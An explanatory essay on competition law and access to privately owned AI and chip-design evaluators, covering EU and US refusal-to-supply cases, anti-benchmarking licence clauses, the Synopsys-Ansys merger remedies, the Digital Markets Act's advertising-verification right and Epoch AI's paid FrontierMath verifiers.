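Chip-design software worked like this long before AlphaEvolve. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the market. *Present and Future of the EDA Oligopoly* (Frazzoli, 2023) quotes Harry Foster of Siemens EDA as saying that each vendor tunes its tools on internal benchmarks made from its customers' designs, which it can't share. A newcomer has no customers, so it has no such designs. Foster and others in the industry doubt that public benchmarks would help much, because every customer's chip is different. They say customers should try the tools on their own work. That is reasonable advice for a large chip company with the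 staff to run trials, but it doesn't give the newcomer anything to tune on.

A company can get a similar advantage from an evaluator it doesn't own if it receives more of the evaluator's data than its rivals do, as the largest developers did on Chatbot Arena.

### A fair return or the exclusion of rivals

Most advantages of this kind are legitimate. A company that spends years building a simulator expects to profit from it, and would have less reason to build one if competitors had to be given access. Competition is supposed to produce better products, even when they drive worse ones out of the market.

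One way to distinguish a fair return from exclusion is to ask whether refusing access would still be profitable if it didn't weaken rivals. Suppose a company licenses its simulator to a rival for $10 million a year and spends $1 million a year supporting it. Ending the licence costs the company $9 million a year. It may have a good reason, such as a leak of its code. But if the decision is profitable only because the rival will have to leave the market, allowing the company to raise its prices, it looks like exclusion. This test is much harder to apply to an owner that has never licensed its simulator, because refusing access doesn't end an existing fee.

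Before going further, the analyst has to define the market and show that the owner is dominant in it. Having the best simulator isn't enough if customers can easily buy from someone else. The analyst then asks these questions in order:

1. Is the evaluator indispensable? Rivals must be unable to compete without it, which is a much stronger condition than that it would improve their products.
2. Can anyone duplicate it? Code is often the easy part. The San Diego team rebuilt AlphaChip's scoring program, but a simulator may also need years of calibration data that only its owner has.
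3. Does the owner compete with the companies that need it? An independent testing company usually earns more by selling to everyone. An owner that also sells the product under test may earn more by refusing.
4. Does the refusal shut rivals out? The analyst looks for lost sales, cancelled products and failed attempts to enter the market, and checks whether something else caused them.
5. Is there a justification? Contamination, security and patient privacy are all good reasons to restrict access. The analyst should still ask whether a milder restriction would work, such as running rivals' systems on the owner's machines.

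Google's data-centre simulator probably doesn't count as indispensable to competitors, because other cloud companies schedule jobs on their own machines and can build simulators from their own records. An auditor may need Google's simulator to check the 0.7 percent claim, but the auditor isn't a competitor that Google has shut out.

A stronger case would be a company that sells medical AI and also owns the only test that hospitals accept. Rivals could write another test in a few months, but hospitals might ignore it.

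### What European courts require

No court or competition authority in Europe or the United States appears to have applied these questions to an AI evaluator. The leading cases are about newspapers, sales data, operating systems and car screens, so any prediction about AI is an argument by analogy.

The European Court of Justice set the strictest European test in *Oscar Bronner* (1998). Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with 3.6 percent of national circulation, while its competitor Mediaprint had 46.8 percent and ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. Bronner asked to use that service for a fee. The Court held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner, had no objective justification, and concerned a service with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner lost because it could still sell its paper through shops,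 kiosks and the post.

The Court also rejected the argument that a small newspaper couldn't afford its own delivery service. Bronner would have had to show at least that a second service was uneconomic for newspapers with a circulation similar to Mediaprint's.

Start-ups would struggle to meet this test for simulators. Suppose a simulator costs €20 million a year to run and saves its owner €2 on each product sold. A start-up that sells 1 million products would save only €2 million, so it couldn't afford one. The owner sells 15 million and saves €30 million. A second company of that size could afford its own simulator, so under *Bronner* the existing one isn't indispensable. The start-up might fairly reply that it will never sell 15 million products without a simulator, but Bronner's newspaper was in the same position.

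A case about sales data is closer to AI benchmarks. IMS Health sold reports on German pharmaceutical sales, divided into small areas called bricks. *Judging Competition Law Recent Case Law of the European Court of Justice* (2024) recounts that IMS gave its map of bricks to pharmacies and doctors for free, which helped make it the industry standard, and that customers adapted their systems to it. A competitor first used its own map of 2,201 areas, but potential customers resisted, so it switched to a map very similar to IMS's, which IMS tried to stop it from using.

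In *IMS Health* (2004), the European Court of Justice ruled that refusing to license such a structure, if it is indispensable, is an abuse if three conditions are met. The competitor must plan to offer new products or services that customers want, the owner must have no objective justification for refusing, and the refusal must reserve the market to the owner by eliminating all competition.

A benchmark could become indispensable in the same way if buyers base their purchasing decisions on it. But a developer that wanted the benchmark only to improve an ordinary chatbot's score would struggle to show that it was offering something new.

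The *Microsoft* judgment of 2007 made these conditions easier to meet. Microsoft had withheld technical information that rival server software needed to work properly with Windows. The EU's second-highest court held that a risk to effective competition was enough, although some rivals were still in the market. It also accepted that holding back technical development could harm consumers, even if nobody could identify a specific new product that the refusal had blocked. The AI equivalent might be a dominant company using a private compatibility test to decide which AI agents can run on its operating system. Rivals who couldn't run that test during development would have a much better case than someone who wanted Google's data-centre simulator.

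Under the most recent case, access doesn't always have to be indispensable. The energy company Enel had an app called JuicePass for finding and booking charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google's main defence was that drivers' use of JuicePass had grown without Android Auto, so access couldn't be indispensable.

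The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this defence in February 2025. Under its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform that it developed for third parties to use, if access would make the other company's app more attractive to consumers. The refusal must still hinder competition, but it can do so even if the rival stays in the market and keeps growing. Google could justify a refusal if access would compromise the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop what Enel needed within a reasonable time, in return for appropriate payment where warranted.

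Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains the difference from *Bronner* by the platform's purpose. Mediaprint built its delivery network for its own use, while a company creates a digital platform so that others can use it. If a court accepted that a simulator was a platform, an AI company that invites outside developers to test their products in it might have trouble refusing a competitor. A company that never admits outsiders is less likely to be forced to admit a competitor. That distinction protects private investment, but it could also discourage owners from opening their evaluators at all.

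### Where American courts differ

US courts are more reluctant to order sharing. The best precedent for a company seeking access is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets, even at full retail price. The competitor's market share fell from about 20 percent to 11. The Supreme Court upheld damages of $7.5 million because the larger company had given up profitable sales, apparently to hurt its competitor, and had no convincing business reason.

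In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. A customer of a competing phone company alleged that Verizon was slow to give competitors the network access that a telecommunications law required. The Court found no antitrust violation. Verizon had not voluntarily sold this kind of access before, so its reluctance didn't suggest that it was sacrificing profits to harm competitors. The Court also warned that forced sharing can discourage investment, requires judges to set prices and terms, and may help competitors collude.

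The differences matter most when the owner has never shared its evaluator or has shared it with only some companies. Each row below assumes that the owner is dominant.

| What the owner does | Likely result in the EU | Likely result in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a simulator for its own use and never shares it | Lawful unless the strict *Bronner* conditions apply | Almost certainly lawful |
| Licenses it to a rival for years, then refuses any price | Possibly an abuse, depending on the effect and the reasons | The rival's best chance, if the owner gave up profits without a good reason |
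| Opens it to outside developers but refuses a competitor | Possibly an abuse even if the competitor can survive without it | Probably lawful without an earlier, profitable arrangement |
| Withholds a test that rivals need to make compatible products | Possibly an abuse, as in *Microsoft* | Difficult to challenge as a simple refusal to deal |

A European court can also let the parties negotiate the price or leave it to a regulator, taking account of the cost and the owner's right to a return. An American judge who followed *Trinko* would see the need to supervise those terms as a reason not to order sharing.

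### Licences that forbid comparison

Contracts can have the same effects on competitors as a closed evaluator, even when the owner sells access. Synopsys' *HAPS Terms & Conditions* cover hardware that engineers use to test chip designs. Customers may not "disclose the results of any benchmarking of the Hardware" to third parties, even if Synopsys helped to produce them. They also may not reverse-engineer the hardware or use it to "develop or enhance any product that competes with a Synopsys product".

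Faes (2011), in *Your mileage may vary. A lot*, quotes a similar anti-benchmarking clause from a Synopsys software licence and says that the other large vendors used them too. Faes founded Sigasi, a small company in the same industry, so he had a commercial interest in changing these clauses. He argues that every academic and start-up with a new idea has to buy and test all the existing tools again, because nobody may publish the results. He also points out that the clause is vague. It clearly covers a table of measurements, but a customer can't tell whether it covers a remark that a bug delayed a chip.

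These clauses also limit audits of AI. Google's licences barred it from naming the commercial programs it compared with AlphaChip in a blind test, so readers can't tell whether AlphaChip beat the strongest program or a weak one.

Cadence has made an exception for universities. In *Supporting the Scientific Method for the Next Generation of Innovators*, Junkin (2022) announced that academic users can share their scripts to support peer review, replication and further research, and asked them to include an acknowledgement. A script records the commands given to the software, so others with a licence can repeat the experiment. Junkin adds that the exception doesn't override any legal agreement, and the announcement doesn't mention benchmark results. A start-up, or an auditor outside a university, would still need permission.

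The best-known US challenge to such a clause began with a magazine review. In 1999 Network World Fusion compared six firewall products, including one from Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software. According to the judgment in *People v. Network Associates*, available on FindLaw, the magazine had apparently asked for permission and been refused. After an unfavourable review, the company complained and quoted its ban on publishing reviews or benchmark results without consent.

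New York's attorney general sued, and won in January 2003 on the narrow ground that the ban's wording was deceptive. Network Associates had listed the ban under "rules and regulations", separately from the licence agreement, which didn't contain it, so customers could have concluded that the ban came from the law or some outside body. The court prohibited the wording and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before using any other language that restricted reviews or tests. It set no penalty because nobody yet knew how many copies carried the clause.

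FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) called the decision novel and a warning to software companies. But the decision didn't make every such clause illegal. A clear ban in a signed business contract wouldn't mislead anyone about its source, so an opponent would need another argument, such as harm to competition.

In some products, Network Associates replaced the ban with a milder request that testers contact it first, to make sure they had the right product and the current version. This addresses the most reasonable objection to outside benchmarks, that they may describe software no longer sold. An auditor negotiating with an AI company could similarly offer to name the version tested and give the company a week to point out mistakes, without giving it a veto.

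### Simulators in the Synopsys and Ansys merger

Authorities have intervened more readily when one simulator owner buys another. In 2025 Synopsys bought Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, for $35 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the merger would raise prices and slow innovation in three markets where the companies competed. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) reports that their combined share was above 60 percent in each.

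| Type of software | What it evaluates | What the companies had to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | How light behaves in large systems, such as a car headlight | Synopsys' products, including Code V and LightTools |
| Photonic | How light behaves at very small scales, such as in fibre-optic devices | Synopsys' products, including RSoft |
| Early power analysis | How much power a chip will use, judged from an early version of its design | Ansys' PowerArtist |

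Keysight Technologies agreed to buy all of them. The FTC's proposed order gave the companies 10 days after the merger to complete the sales and appointed a monitor. The merger closed on July 17, but Synopsys (2025) announced only on October 10 that it had all required approvals and expected to complete the sales about a week later. The FTC approved the final order 3–0.

Merger law made the FTC's case easier than a refusal-to-supply case would have been, because the FTC didn't have to prove that any simulator was indispensable or that a competitor had already lost access. US guidelines presume harm when the merged company has more than 30 percent of a market and the merger raises an index of concentration by more than 100. The increase is twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares. If Synopsys had 35 percent of a market and Ansys had 30, the merger would raise the index by 2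 × 35 × 30 = 2,100.

The European Commission's *Commission approves Synopsys' acquisition of Ansys subject to conditions* reports that officials also considered whether the merged company could bundle its products or make them work badly with other companies' tools. The Commission accepted the sales as a full remedy, but China's regulator required more. According to Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus*, it imposed conditions for at least ten years, including fair supply to Chinese customers, no bundling, and agreements to keep products working with those of other vendors.

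These remedies preserved a choice between simulators but didn't open any of them. Keysight can keep PowerArtist's code as secret as Ansys did. Still, a customer or auditor with two independent power estimates for the same chip can notice when they disagree. If a large AI developer wanted to buy a testing company, an authority could use merger law to ask what would happen to rivals that relied on its tests. Restoring their access after the merger would be much harder.

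### A legal right to verify advertising

Advertisers have long faced a problem similar to that of AI auditors. A platform sells an advertisement, measures how many people saw it, and bills the advertiser based on that count. The EU's Digital Markets Act gives advertisers a right to check the platform's measurements.

Article 6(8) of the EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Gatekeepers must give advertisers and publishers, and any third parties they authorise, free access on request to the gatekeepers' performance-measuring tools and to the data needed for independent verification. The data must include both totals and more detailed records, in a form that lets advertisers and publishers run their own measurement tools. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the Act covers services offered to users in the EU, wherever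 the gatekeeper is based.

Suppose a platform reports that 900,000 people saw an advertisement and the advertiser's own method gives 700,000. Neither side can find the cause from the totals alone, but with the detailed records the advertiser might discover that the platform counts an advertisement as seen when only half of it appears on the screen.

There is still little evidence on how well the right works. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists better advertising transparency among the Act's early benefits and concludes that the Act doesn't need revising. But the Commission enforces the law it was reviewing, and the law had fully applied for only two years. None of the seven non-compliance investigations the Commission had opened by then concerned advertising measurement. This could mean that Google, Amazon and Meta, the gatekeepers with designated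 advertising services, are complying, or that the Commission has had other priorities. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), some respondents complained that enforcement of the Act as a whole was incomplete, too weak or too slow, and that gatekeepers complied in form only.

Article 6(8) is still a useful model for AI because it gives an advertiser both the owner's measuring tool and the data to test that tool against another one. The advertiser doesn't have to prove that the tool is indispensable or that the gatekeeper has shut out a competitor. An equivalent for AI might let any business that buys a system relying on a published score appoint an auditor to run the evaluator and read the logs behind that score.

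The right would need two changes. It would have to belong to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, or be exercised through an enclave, because giving test questions to every customer would ruin a private benchmark. Lawmakers would also have to decide who counts as a customer. Nobody outside Google buys its data-centre scheduling, but Google Cloud cites the 0.7 percent figure when it sells AlphaEvolve, so buyers of that service could reasonably ask for the evidence.

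The current Act doesn't create such a right. In its review, the Commission names AI as an area that needs particular attention. The 23 services it had designated by April 2026 include search engines, browsers and app stores, but no stand-alone AI model.

### Epoch AI's paid verifiers

An owner can also promise fair access when no law requires it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement for its Open Problems benchmark introduced 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Each problem has a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution on an ordinary computer. The problems and prompts are public, but Epoch AI charges for the verifiers.

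Epoch AI says it charges the fee so that users help pay for new problems, because problems take a lot of work to write and it removes each one once someone has published the answer. It also promises to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". When a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must notify Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three share the right to publish the solution.

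These pilot terms fix the worst problem with the original FrontierMath, OpenAI's privileged access. Epoch AI also doesn't sell AI models, so it has little reason to favour any developer except as a source of income. Buyers must report successes, which stops them from keeping a solution as private training material. But the announcement doesn't require them to report failures. A company could try all 14 problems with 50 versions of its model, solve one, and advertise that result without mentioning the other attempts.

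The fee matters most for optimisation. A buyer can let a program like AlphaEvolve propose thousands of solutions and learn from each rejection. Academics, independent researchers and small start-ups can try the public prompts, but they don't get this feedback unless they can pay. Uniform terms don't help them much, because a $50,000 fee, for example, would be trivial for a leading developer but a quarter of the budget of a research group with $200,000. Epoch AI's announcement doesn't give the price or specify whether "uniformly" means that everyone pays the same.

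How much the fee excludes people also depends on the problem. One requires a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, and a mathematician could write a program to check for it. Others require a general method, which the verifier tests on a chosen set of large numbers. Outsiders could write their own checks for these too, but couldn't be sure that the official verifier would give the same result.

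Epoch AI could reduce the exclusion cheaply, since the verifiers run on ordinary computers. It could give everyone 20 free checks per problem per month, for example, and charge only for the thousands that an automated search needs. It could also publish each verifier once someone has solved the problem, so that outsiders could look for errors in it.

### The case against early intervention

Many competition scholars think authorities should wait. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told the US Justice Department that fears about large companies' data were overblown. Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon had enormous amounts of data and years of AI experience, yet the start-up OpenAI had the most successful chatbot. They also argue that "AI" isn't one market, and that some AI products compete with ordinary software. An authority that defines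 a market too narrowly will find dominance where there is none, and may then hold back a large company that would have been the strongest competitor to the current leader.

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Abbott and Marar (2025) treat data as a cost of doing business. They would call it a barrier to entry only if it leaves consumers worse off than an intervention would. They argue that new companies can raise capital, buy data or generate it artificially. OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed it. Abbott and Marar warn that forced sharing would discourage companies from creating valuable data, and think that existing antitrust law can deal with abuses when they occur.

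Their evidence on chatbots is good, and it should make analysts cautious about claiming that any AI company is dominant. Google has since caught up with OpenAI. This weakens the argument that Google's data gave it no advantage, but strengthens the argument that leaders can lose their lead.

The argument extends less clearly to evaluators. Developers can buy text, images and expert answers from many suppliers, but nobody sells a simulator calibrated on a competitor's data centres or millions of its driverless trips. People also know that sixteen laboratories overtook GPT-4 largely from comparing the models on tests that no single developer controlled. If the important tests became private, a market might remain just as competitive, but outsiders would find that harder to judge.

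Waiting also carries a risk that depends on how fast the advantage grows. If a private evaluator gives its owner a steady lead of a few percent, a court can deal with it years later. But if better designs attract more users, and their data improve the evaluator and lead to still better designs, competitors may be gone by the time a case ends. An authority that is unsure which situation it faces could collect evidence before ordering anyone to share an evaluator. It could ask large developers which evaluators they use to choose between products, who else has asked for access, and why they refused any requests.

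### When rivals share an evaluator

Opening an evaluator to everyone can also harm competition. Developers that regularly send unreleased products to the same evaluator give its operator a detailed view of the whole industry's plans. If the operator shares that information, or if the developers own the operator jointly, each developer can see how close the others are to a better product, and one that learns its competitors are a year behind has less reason to hurry.

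A shared evaluator can influence prices more directly. Suppose three online shops tune their pricing software in the same simulator, and the simulator assumes that competitors will match any price cut. Each shop's software will learn that price cuts are unprofitable, so all three will keep prices high without their managers ever speaking to each other. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, and alleged that landlords had used it to share private data and avoid competing with each other.

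The risk is smaller for a test of mathematics or driving safety, where developers gain by beating each other's scores. Even there, they might agree that a score of 80 percent is good enough and stop trying to improve. Their systems would also share the evaluator's mistakes, so every car on the road might handle the same kind of wet corner badly.

An authority that orders access should therefore require the evaluator's operator to be independent of the developers. The operator should give each developer only its own results until that developer's product is on sale, then publish them to everyone at once. It should keep prices, customer lists and launch dates out of the evaluator unless the test needs them. For a pricing simulator, it would be safer for each company to build its own, even though that means paying for the same work several times.
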